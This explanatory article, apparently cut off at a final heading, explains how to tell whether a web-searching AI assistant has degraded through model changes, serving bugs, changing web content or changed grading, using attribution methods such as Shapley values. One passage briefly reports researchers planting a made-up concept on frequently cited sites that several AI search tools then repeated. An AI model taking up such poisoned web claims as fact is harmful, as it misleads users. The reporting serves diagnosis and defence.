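# Telling whether an AI system has got worse or the information it reads has

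## What an AI system takes in, and what it means for it to get worse

An AI assistant that searches the web builds its answers from a trained model, which stays the same until someone replaces it, and from web pages, which change every day. The answers can get worse because the model has got worse, because the pages have, or both. They can also seem worse only because the test that measures them has changed.

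Take an invented but ordinary complaint. Every quarter an analyst asks a search-connected assistant for a company's sales. In spring the assistant cited the report that the company had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In autumn the same question brings a slightly different figure, and the citation leads to a content farm, a site that mass-produces cheap pages to catch search traffic. The analyst concludes that the model has got worse. Perhaps it has, but any of these changes could produce the same screen:

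- The provider put a newer model behind the same product name, and the newer model writes different search queries.
- A bug in the software that runs the model now drops part of what the search returned.
- Someone edited the assistant's standing instructions. In the benchmark *FrontierFinance* (2026), the instructions for one finance agent include the line "SEC filings are the most authoritative source of financial data". Deleting a line like that might be enough.
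- The search company that supplies the results changed its ranking.
- The content farm published a page that matches the question better than the filing does, or the filing moved to another address.
- The newer model's training text already contained the content farm's figure.
- The analyst worded the question a little differently.
- Nothing changed, except that the analyst has started to click on the citations.

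### One question on its way through the system

The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a procedure runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text a little better each time. The weights stay fixed after training, and a model version is one such fixed set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that an updated version gets a new name. Some of its older short names instead point to the most recent dated version, so a developer who uses one can end up with a different model without having changed anything.

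The operator is whoever runs the assistant. The system is everything the operator controls: the model, the serving software around it, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and the retriever (the search component that selects and ranks documents). The input environment is what the system reads but does not control, mainly the live web.

When the analyst's question arrives, the model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. A company's sales two years ago could plausibly count as either. The operator can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. If the model does not search, it gives a closed-book answer, which comes from the weights alone,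 so the state of the web that day does not affect it.

If the model does search, the search engine usually receives different words from the ones the analyst typed. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* describes how ChatGPT rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and how stored memories and the user's rough location can affect them. A request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco if the stored memories show that the user is a vegan in San Francisco. So the same typed question can fetch different pages for two people, or for one person on different dates.

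The operator has only partial control over the next component, the retriever. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing and, for structured results such as finance, third-party data providers. An operator in this position chooses its suppliers, and with a tool like Anthropic's it can restrict a search to allowed sites or block particular ones, but it does not write the supplier's ranking formula or the pages. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a framework for repairing such systems, proposes a sensible rule for assigning fault when the wrong documents come back. The model is at fault if the query contained a name it had made up, and the retriever is at fault if the query was sound and specific but still fetched nothing useful.

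The system then cuts the documents into passages and places some of them in the model's input. The operator sets the length and number of these passages, and both settings can affect the answers considerably. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) put the same 500 questions to one pipeline under many settings. With the shortest passages, cutting up the documents lost the answers to 23 of the questions before any search began. Raising the number of passages from two to five increased the share of questions for which the search found the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%, but the answers got worse, with a score for their word overlap with the correct answer falling from 0.510 to 0.426. The model in that experiment was small and old, and a current one would probably cope better with the extra text.

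Finally the model, now acting as the generator, writes an answer from the passages, and a grader judges the answer. The grader may be the analyst, a paid annotator or another AI model. An operator controls its own graders but not its customers or outside auditors.

It is hard to tell from a bad answer which of these steps failed. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a fault at a known step of a three-step search, let the system continue, and tested whether several diagnostic methods could locate the fault. One method picked the first step in 96% of failures, wherever the fault was. For faults at the second or third step, the better methods identified the correct step only 25% to 48% of the time. Those methods had the whole record of the search, whereas the analyst has only the answer and its citation.

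### Facts in the weights and facts in the documents

Answering a question by first fetching documents and placing them in the model's input is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who wrote one version of the idea as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

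Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ one of the $k$ documents that the retriever ranks highest. The first factor is the probability that the retriever assigns to document $z$ for this question, and the second is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer $y$ when given $z$. The subscripts $\eta$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of the retriever and the generator. Today's assistants generally skip the sum and put several documents into the input together, but the answer still depends on the documents. Replacing them can therefore change the answer even if both sets of weights stay the same.

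Lewis and colleagues showed how large that effect can be. They listed 82 political offices and similar posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model who held each post, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. The model correctly named 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 copy and 4% with the 2016 copy. For the 2016 office-holders, the figures were 70% with the 2016 copy and 12% with the 2018 copy. The model was the same throughout, but somebody who saw only the score drop from 68% to 4% would reasonably suspect that it was broken.

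The separation is imperfect because the weights also hold facts. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the same kind of system still answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Facts stored in the weights may therefore hide some damage to the documents, at least when those facts predate the model's training, but they don't help with newer information such as last quarter's sales.

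### Four places where a decline can start

A decline can begin in the model or its serving software. Possible causes include new weights, altered settings, bugs, and edits to the system prompt or to any retriever the operator runs itself. A ranking change at an outside search company is a borderline case, because it comes from outside the operator's system, like a change in the web, but the pages themselves are the same.

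A change in the input environment at answering time can make answers worse even if nothing else has changed. The obvious cause is pollution, meaning spam, false claims or mass-produced AI text. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four of the tools were citing it within a week. The researchers' other topics mostly failed to get through, so the result doesn't show that anyone can plant any claim. The environment also gets worse when good pages disappear. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 761,495 citations by ten search-connected models, describes a model that cited an ideal source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, at an address that had gone offline months earlier.

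A count of bad pages at one date doesn't show a decline, though. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran 712 queries through four AI search engines, and a detection program labelled about 16% of the cited sources AI-generated. Without the same measurement from an earlier date, nobody can tell whether that share has risen. Some AI-written pages are also perfectly good.

Polluted text can also enter the training data of a later model. The harm then appears only with that model, and cleaning up the web doesn't remove it, because it is already in the model's weights. The extreme form is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated text lose accuracy or variety.

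Finally, the measurement can change, because a score depends on the questions, the answer key and the grader as well as on the system. Seo and colleagues used an AI model, gpt-4o-mini, for all their grading and found that it agreed well with human annotators. If they had switched to a stricter grader halfway through, every system would have suddenly seemed to get worse. Benchmark contamination, where test questions or answers leak to the model, raises scores on the old test and makes a switch to an uncontaminated one look like a decline.

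The score can also move because users have started to ask different things, even when none of the four causes is involved. This is a confounder, an outside factor whose effect on the score can be mistaken for one of those causes. Seo and colleagues found that for most models the share of citations to unsuitable kinds of source nearly doubles on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and finance. Suppose the share is 20% on ordinary questions and 40% on high-stakes ones. If high-stakes questions grow from a fifth of the traffic to half, the average rises from 24% to 30%, even though the system handles each question as before. Asking the same set of questions at both dates removes this problem, provided that memory and location settings also stay the same.

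### What "worse" can mean

The analyst's complaint combines two problems, a wrong figure and a poor source, and either can occur without the other. Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Support is whether the cited page backs the claim, and even a true claim can lack it. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the cited sources did not back one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Whether a source is suitable is a separate question, since a content farm may back a claim word for word.

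An AI system's answers can become less varied even while each one stays acceptable. Graphite, a firm that sells advice on visibility in AI search, simulated assistants that read pages derived from earlier AI answers. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, and its simulation does not establish that live search has become less varied in this way.

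False claims and refusals need separate counts because a system can decline to answer. Fewer refusals help a user with an easy question. But a system that stops declining hard questions will get some right and some wrong, so its accuracy over all questions and its number of false claims can both rise.

The figures from Seo and colleagues show that a system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited an unsuitable kind of source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented the cited page in 42.3% of citations. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. An operator that switched from GPT-5 to Claude Haiku would receive complaints much like the analyst's, that blogs had replaced official pages, even though its answers now represented their sources much more accurately.

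### Why the cause decides the remedy

The fix has to match the cause, because rolling back to last spring's model does not clean up the web, filtering out content farms does not fix a serving bug, and neither repairs a faulty test. For the analyst's complaint, the evidence gives some reason to check the search before the model. Seo and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in source suitability to differences between providers and under 4% to differences between models from the same provider. Two Claude models of different sizes that shared a search service differed by less than 1.6 percentage points. But providers also train their models differently, so the 96% is an upper limit on what search explains.

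*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of the model and the search tool by changing one at a time. It paired two DeepSeek models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not, with two search tools, Tavily and Gensee, and scored the quality of the cited sources out of 100. The plain model with Tavily scored 70.1. Switching only the search tool to Gensee raised the score to 76.0, and switching only to the reasoning model raised it to 75.8. Making both changes gave 74.1, less than either change alone. One author is affiliated with Gensee's maker, and gaps of a point or two on 100 questions may be noise. Still, the combined gain was clearly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which makes it hard to say how much of it came from the model and how much from the search tool.

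## How to divide a decline between the model and its inputs

Jin and colleagues scored all four combinations of two models and two search tools, so they could see that their two improvements overlapped. Someone who notices a decline usually has only two scores, one from before and one from after. They can't work out from these how much of the decline came from the model, though with all four scores they could do so up to a point.

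### Four scores and two orders

In an invented example, an operator tests its assistant in spring on a fixed set of questions, and 80% of the answers are correct. By autumn the operator has switched to a newer model, the web has changed, and accuracy on the same questions is 66%. The operator kept the old model and a copy of the old web, so it can also test the old model with the new web and the new model with the old web.

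| Accuracy (%) | Old web | New web |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| New model | 82 | 66 |

If the model changes first, accuracy rises 2 points, from 80 to 82, and the change in the web then lowers it 16 points, to 66. If the web changes first, accuracy falls 10 points, from 80 to 70, and the new model then lowers it another 4, to 66. Both calculations are correct, even though the same model swap raises accuracy in one order and lowers it in the other.

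They disagree because of the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when model and web have both changed. If the two separate effects simply added up, the new model on the new web would score 80 + 2 − 10 = 72. It scores 66, so the interaction is −6:

$$66 - 82 - 70 + 80 = -6$$

A new model could produce this pattern if it relied more on the pages it retrieved, since that helps when the pages are good and hurts when they are bad. Experimenters can measure such effects directly by giving corrupted documents to different models.

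The operator starts with only two scores, 80 for the old model on the old web and 66 for the new model on the new web. The new model did not exist in spring, and by autumn the old web is gone unless somebody saved it. Those two scores are compatible with any division of the fall. The model would account for all of it if the new model scored 66 on the old web and the old model scored 80 on the new web, and the web would account for all of it if those two scores were swapped. To divide the fall, the operator therefore needs the two middle cells. Testing the new model on the old web requires a corpus snapshot, a saved copy of the documents from one date. For the old model on the new web, the operator needs the old weights or a pivot system, which is a reference system run unchanged at both dates. With only one of the middle cells, the operator can divide the fall by changing the model and the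 web in one order, but can't tell how large the interaction is.

The interaction of −6 is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 separately drawn questions in each cell, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, because it combines the errors of four scores. Asking the same questions in every cell normally reduces the standard error, but an interaction of that size would still be hard to detect with only 100 questions.

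### Sharing out the interaction

Banks have the same difficulty when a forecast of loan losses turns out wrong and they must say which part of the forecast was at fault. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, illustrate it with a model that forecasts sales as price times volume. The forecast was $2 times 16 units, or $32, and the outcome was $1 times 10 units, or $10. Analysts commonly correct one component at a time and watch the gap of $22 close. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns $12 to volume and $10 to price, so each component looks like the worse one in one of the two orders. The interaction is worth $6, and all of it goes to whichever component the analyst corrects first. (The web example runs forwards from the old state instead of backwards from the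 error, so there the interaction goes to whichever cause changes last.)

Mei and Lin recommend averaging each cause's effect over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. In the web example, the model's share is the average of +2 and −4, which is −1, and the web's share is the average of −16 and −10, which is −13. The shares add up to the fall of 14. With two causes, each cause gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

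The same rule works on the real scores from Jin and colleagues. The interaction is −7.6, larger in size than either separate gain (5.7 points for the model and 5.9 for the search tool). Either change alone helped a good deal, and adding the other then did slight harm. The Shapley shares are 1.9 and 2.1, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that each change helped a little.

The argument for using Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide a change among its causes that meets four conditions. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these conditions for changes in business measures. The shares must add up to the total change. A cause that makes no difference in any combination of causes gets no share. Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. If a measure is the sum of two others, each cause's share for that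 measure is the sum of its shares for the other two.

These rules are sensible for bookkeeping, but they don't determine who is to blame for an interaction, and splitting it equally is a convention. Most people would blame the new model for the −6 interaction if it trusted retrieved pages too readily, but they would blame spammers if spammers had studied the model's queries and written pages to match them. Both explanations fit the same four scores, so the Shapley shares are −1 and −13 in either case.

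A Shapley share is also a poor guide to how much a repair would gain. An operator who sees the model's share of −1 might expect to gain a point by going back to the old model, but doing so would gain 4 points on the current web, from 66 to 70. Restoring the old web while keeping the new model would gain 16, from 66 to 82. The two gains add up to 20, more than the fall itself, because each repair removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

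Some conclusions hold whatever the convention. The web's effect was between −16 and −10 points and the model's was between −4 and +2, so the web was the main cause of the decline in either order. If an operator can show that the same weights, software and settings produced the answers at both dates, the system's contribution is zero in every order.

The list of candidate causes matters as much as the rule. Zhou and colleagues describe an online service with two data centres. In one, successful requests rose from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50. In the other, they rose from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100. The overall success rate still fell from 71.4% to 66.7%, because a much larger share of the traffic went to the weaker centre. With traffic and success rates as the two causes, the Shapley shares are about −12.4 points for the shift in traffic and +7.6 for the better rates. An analyst who had not listed traffic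 as a cause could not have explained the fall. But each added cause doubles the number of scores needed. Three causes, such as the model, the web and the mix of questions, need eight scores, and adding a possible change of grader makes it sixteen.

### Estimating scores that nobody measured

If nobody can run the missing combinations, it is sometimes possible to estimate them from data. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, worked out a general way to do this for one fixed model that performs worse in a new setting. All the candidate causes are changes in the data, so the method divides up the environment's side of the table and leaves the model alone. It has four steps:

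1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For hospital patients, age might influence vital signs, and both might influence the risk of death. The graph breaks the data into separate distributions, such as the distribution of ages and the distribution of vital signs at a given age. These distributions are the "players" among whom the method shares out the decline.
2. For every set of players, imagine data in which those distributions have changed and the others have stayed as they were.
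3. Estimate the model's error on that imaginary data by reweighting real examples from the old setting. If people over 80 were 5% of the old patients and are 15% of the new ones, each old patient over 80 counts three times. In practice the weights come from classifiers that learn to tell old examples from new ones.
4. Average each player's contribution over all orders.

In symbols, if $C$ is the set of players and $\mathrm{Val}(S)$ is the change in error when only the distributions in $S$ have changed, the share of player $d$ is

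$$\mathrm{Attr}(d)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{d\}}\binom{|C|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[\mathrm{Val}(S\cup\{d\})-\mathrm{Val}(S)\bigr]$$

With two players this is the average of two orders, as in the web example.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on intensive-care records. They trained a model to predict deaths at four hospitals in the American Midwest, applied it to four in the South, and gave the method data from only 250 Southern patients. They had removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data so that age would be a known cause of the decline. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that increase, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method found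 the cause that the researchers had planted, which is a fair test, but nobody knows the right answer for the other 70% of the gap.

The causal graph has to come from outside the data, because observational data alone can't, in general, show which variable causes which. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts $Y$ from $X$, whose error grows by exactly the same amount in two cases. If $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ has changed, a correct division assigns all of the growth to $Y$. If $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ has changed, it assigns all of the growth to $X$.

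### Different inputs, or different right answers

A coarser division needs less causal knowledge. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives. Outcome shift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the standard formula for separating the two:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{L(\text{new},\text{old})-L(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{covariate term}}+\underbrace{L(\text{new},\text{new})-L(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{outcome term}}$$

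Here $\Delta$ is the change in the model's average error. $L$ is the average error for given inputs (first argument) and a given relation between inputs and right answers (second argument), so $L(\text{new},\text{old})$ is the error on the new inputs under the old relation. The covariate term is the change in error from switching to the new inputs while keeping the old relation. The outcome term is the further change from switching to the new relation on the new inputs. Because the formula changes the inputs first, the outcome term includes the whole interaction between the two changes.

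For a search-connected assistant, the input would be the question together with the retrieved passages. An example of covariate shift is the search returning more pages of a kind that always misled the model. An example of outcome shift is a page naming a company's chief executive that stays the same after the company appoints somebody else. The model's weights are the same in both cases.

The formula assumes that each new input had some counterpart among the old ones, because there is no old relation to apply to inputs that never occurred before. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. Their method, DISDE, has three terms:

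$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{old to shared inputs}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{shared to new inputs}}$$

$P$ is the old data, $Q$ the new data and $S$ the inputs they share. $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the model's average errors on a given input under the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes. A large first term means that the new data contain more of the hard cases the model had already met, and a large last term means that the model is failing on cases it had rarely or never seen.

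Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Of the drop, 0.78 points came from the move to inputs common to both states, 6.29 from a changed relation between inputs and employment, and 1.35 from inputs unfamiliar from West Virginia, with standard errors of roughly a point. The changed relation reflected a missing input. The researchers had left out education, and people in Maryland are more educated, which made it look as if employment worked differently there. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

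An apparent change in the relation between inputs and outcomes may only mean that nobody recorded what changed. Suppose a false web page looks exactly like a reliable one in everything the analyst records. The same recorded input now has a different chance of leading to a correct answer, so the method classifies the change as outcome shift. If the analyst also records that the page comes from a content farm, the method classifies the same change as covariate shift.

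DISDE can also help to choose a remedy. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Nearly all of the drop, 17.21 points, came from unfamiliar inputs, and retraining on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

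### Adding a replaced model

All of these calculations keep the model fixed. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, consider an operator that replaces a model $Q$ with a model $\tilde Q$ trained on newer data, and ask how the replacement does on the old inputs. In the web example, that is the comparison between 80 and 82. They show that the size of the change in error can't exceed the sum of four terms:

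$$|\Delta R|\le G_Q+G_{\tilde Q}+D_{Q,\tilde Q}+\mathrm{COSP}$$

The two $G$ terms are the gaps between each model's measured error on its own sample and its true error on data of that kind. $D$ is the difference between the old model's measured error on the old sample and the new model's on the new sample. It splits into a data effect and a model effect. Running both models on the same new inputs and measuring how far apart their outputs are gives a limit on the model effect. COSP, the covariate shift penalty, is the difference between the new model's error on the new inputs and its error on the old ones.

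TRACE includes a term for the model, but the method only puts an upper limit on the change and doesn't divide it between the model and its inputs. The limit applies only to the size of the change, so it would hold equally for a model that improved by 2 points and one that got worse by 2. A larger term also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anjidani and colleagues adapted an image classifier to paintings, using two different rules for choosing the training examples. After 250 examples, the model-change measure was higher under one rule than the other (66.56 against 44.68), but the error on the original photographs changed less under that rule (4.48 against 5.11).

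TRACE may be more useful for warning of harmful updates. In a test of 20 candidate replacements for an image classifier, a simplified TRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual harm, and a single threshold perfectly separated the harmful updates from the safe ones. A simple measure of the models' confidence separated them nearly as well, scoring 0.98 where 1 is perfect. TRACE also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), so it offers no guarantee when the right answers for the same inputs have changed.

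### Faults between the world and the model

The methods so far also treat the recorded inputs as accurate, which can be a mistake. When Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in one group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether a change has hurt any sizeable group and then looks for variables that could explain it. It identified the number of emergency visits as a possible source of both covariate and outcome shift, but the two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant effect of covariate shift, so part of the apparent difference between patients had come from record-keeping.

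*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on the distinction between real changes in behaviour and faults in the data. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers really listen less, more of them will leave. If a fault in joining two tables replaces some people's listening counts with zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way, but nobody is any more likely to leave. The activity figures alone can't show which happened. Reweighting, one way to estimate the model's performance, assumes a real change in the population. Its estimate of the model's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Assuming that performance hadn't changed would have given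 errors of 0.12 and 0.09 in the same two cases.

Leest and colleagues take older data for which they know the right answers and reproduce the known faults in it, for example by blanking out the same share of values. They reweight the data to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not affected, and then run the model on it. In effect, this fills in the missing cells of the table. To estimate how much a repair would help, they run the test again with one fault removed and everything else left in its current state. This gives the gain, 4 or 16 points in the web example, which is usually what an operator needs to know.

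On twelve public datasets with artificially missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.63 points when the method reproduced both the faults and the population change. It was 3.80 with the population change alone, 3.95 with the faults alone and 4.81 with no adjustment. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate.

The subscriber example also shows that a fault's size is a poor guide to its harm. In week 6 a join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9 correcting a mix-up in monetary units would have brought by far the largest gain, but a test that ignored the population change made this repair look slightly harmful. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. The researchers had also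 planted all the faults themselves, and in most tests they assumed that the operator had already identified them.

A search-connected assistant can have the same two problems. The pages may have lost the relevant table, or the operator's software may drop tables before the model reads the page. In both cases the model receives a passage with no figures. Comparing the page with the text the model received would show which problem occurred, if someone logged both.

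### Calling the remainder "the model"

A tempting shortcut is to measure the causes that are easy to measure and attribute whatever is left to the model. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, turns this into a procedure for credit scoring. The KS statistic measures how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who don't. When it falls, the procedure goes through four steps:

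1. Check by resampling whether the fall is larger than chance would produce and clearly beyond the bank's limit.
2. Adjust for loan products that have come, gone or changed their share of the business.
3. Reweight the old borrowers to resemble the new ones.
4. If a large fall remains, treat it as evidence that the model has degraded.

The early steps are useful and work in Wang's simulations. In one, the share of high-risk borrowers rose from 35% to 75% and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers to match the new mix gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in mix explained roughly the whole fall.

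The last step doesn't follow. The first item on Wang's list of what the remainder may contain is a change in how borrowers' attributes relate to repayment, which is a change in the world. In another simulation, the inputs have the same distribution in both periods, the KS statistic falls from 74.6% to 27.3%, and Wang describes this as genuine model decay. But a fixed scoring formula applied to the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of scores. In a real bank, such a fall would mean that different people had started to default, that someone had altered the formula, or that the bank had begun to record defaults differently. Under the procedure, all of these would count as model degradation. Replacing the model might be reasonable in each case except the last, but knowing the remedy wouldn't do much to identify the cause.

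The remainder also contains every cause that nobody listed and any error in the earlier steps. In the simulation with identical input distributions, the classifier that checks for a difference scored 0.644, not very far below the 0.772 it scored when the difference was real. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the periods apart. The error in reading hospital records in the SHIFT study would also have gone into the remainder if nobody had checked the extraction.

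The web example shows the problem even with a complete list. Suppose the operator tests the old model on the new web, finds a loss of 10 points, and subtracts it from the total fall of 14. The operator attributes the remaining −4 to a worse model. But the new model scores 2 points higher than the old one on the old web, and the −4 is the sum of that improvement and an interaction of −6. Now suppose that a stricter grader marked only the final test and accounted for 3 of the 14 points. The remainder would still be −4, but 3 of those 4 points would come from the grader rather than the model or the web.

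The shortcut is just as unreliable in reverse. An operator that finds no bug in its software can't attribute the rest of a decline to the web, because elimination works only when the list of possible causes is complete. People usually investigate a decline because they don't know what the possible causes are.

### Where open web text breaks the assumptions

Most of these methods were developed for tables, where each row is a patient or a borrower and each column has a fixed meaning. Web text fits their assumptions less well, starting with the assumption that old and new inputs overlap. Reweighting changes how much each old example counts, but it can't add examples that the old collection lacks. A page about an event in October, for instance, has no counterpart in a collection from April. Cai and colleagues state that their division is invalid if the old and new inputs don't overlap at all.

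Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, mixes old and new examples and trains two classifiers to predict which period each example comes from. One is given only the input, and the other is also given the right answer. If the answer improves the prediction, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In a simulation where only the inputs moved apart, Oda's measure correctly stayed within 0.002 of zero, while the change estimated by an older method, which trains a model on each dataset and swaps them, grew from 0.001 to 0.346. But if the first classifier can already date nearly every example, the right answer can't improve the prediction much, whether or not the relation has changed. A small value is then inconclusive, and Oda advises deferring the decision. Web pages full of new names and dates would often cause this problem.

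One way round this is to turn each text into a list of numbers that captures its general meaning, so that new pages can resemble old ones. Singh and colleagues did this with online comments and detected drops in accuracy. However, their method can identify which aspect of the text was responsible only if somebody specifies the relevant concepts in advance. Factual questions carry a further risk, because two passages that differ only in a sales figure may produce almost identical lists, even though the figure is what the analyst cares about.

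The causal structure is harder still. Zhang and colleagues assume a known graph with every variable observed, and distributions that change independently of one another. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that needs no causal knowledge, although Singh and colleagues caution that methods with weaker assumptions generally need large datasets. On the web, the changes are not independent. Publishers write pages to suit the search ranking, and search companies alter the ranking in response. A newer model may have learned from the same polluted text that it later retrieves, in which case the change in the web helped cause the change in the model. The two-by-two table would still assign that harm to the model, which correctly identifies the component that now needs fixing but not where the damage began.

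A grader marks the model against labels, which are the right answers. In the subscriber example, they arrived after 37 days. For open web questions, somebody usually has to establish them by hand, and they may differ between the two dates. If a company changed its chief executive in July, a model reading the April web should get credit for the old name. Marking every cell against the autumn answers would make the old web look worse than it was and so hide part of the decline. The operator can avoid this by using only questions whose answers stayed the same, but then the result doesn't cover recent events, for which an assistant depends most on the web.

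## Changes in the model and the software that serves it

An operator can rule out changes in the web by testing the system on tasks that need no web pages, such as arithmetic or repairing a program whose files are all provided. If the answers get worse while the tasks and grading stay the same, the cause is in the operator's own system. Many of the best-documented declines come from coding assistants for this reason, and in several of them the model's weights never changed.

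### What can change behind one model name

The obvious possibility is that the model's weights have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model with twice as many weights. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog.

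An operator can also quantize a model, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether models use their knowledge of later events in decisions set at an earlier date. Researchers ran one Qwen model at three precisions for this test. One effect measured 19.3 percentage points in the 8-bit version and 17.2 in a 4-bit version, close enough to pass their stability check. The 16-bit version failed the check. Precision can therefore change a result, but using fewer bits doesn't always change it more or make the model worse.

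When a developer publicly releases a model's weights, many companies can host it, each with its own numerical precision, software and limits. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differ by up to 4.8 points on a general measure of quality and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so unless each endpoint answered them many times, chance could account for much of the larger gap. Hosts also differ in their safety filters and in the length of input they accept, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name doesn't identify the service a customer will get.

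Then there is the serving software, which can lower quality without crashing. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied 70 resolved bugs of this kind in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was normal-looking text with lower test scores. The causes were spread widely:

- 30.6% were in the logic of the serving engine.
- 25.5% were in the code that defines a particular model.
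- 24.5% were in the low-level routines that run on the chip.
- 19.4% were rounding errors, with no mistake in the logic at all.

A bug in vLLM, software that runs language models, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense test by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. The software misapplied the setting that limits how far back in the text some layers of the network can draw information from. When asked to total a sandwich order, the model correctly answered $29 in a trusted implementation, but the same weights in vLLM produced a tidy-looking calculation and a total of $100.

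That comparison is also how Gu and colleagues locate such bugs. They run the same weights in the suspect software and in a trusted reference, and compare the intermediate numbers one component at a time. Rounding makes the numbers differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so they use a ratio:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert+\epsilon}$$

$X_T$ is a component's output in the suspect software, $X_R$ its output in the reference at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ its output in the reference at full precision. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the suspect software's error is no larger than rounding would explain. The first component at which the ratio jumps and stays high probably contains the bug. On a collection of real bugs, the first diagnosis was right 80% of the time. Few methods distinguish software faults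 from changes in the weights so cleanly, but this one requires access to the weights.

### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

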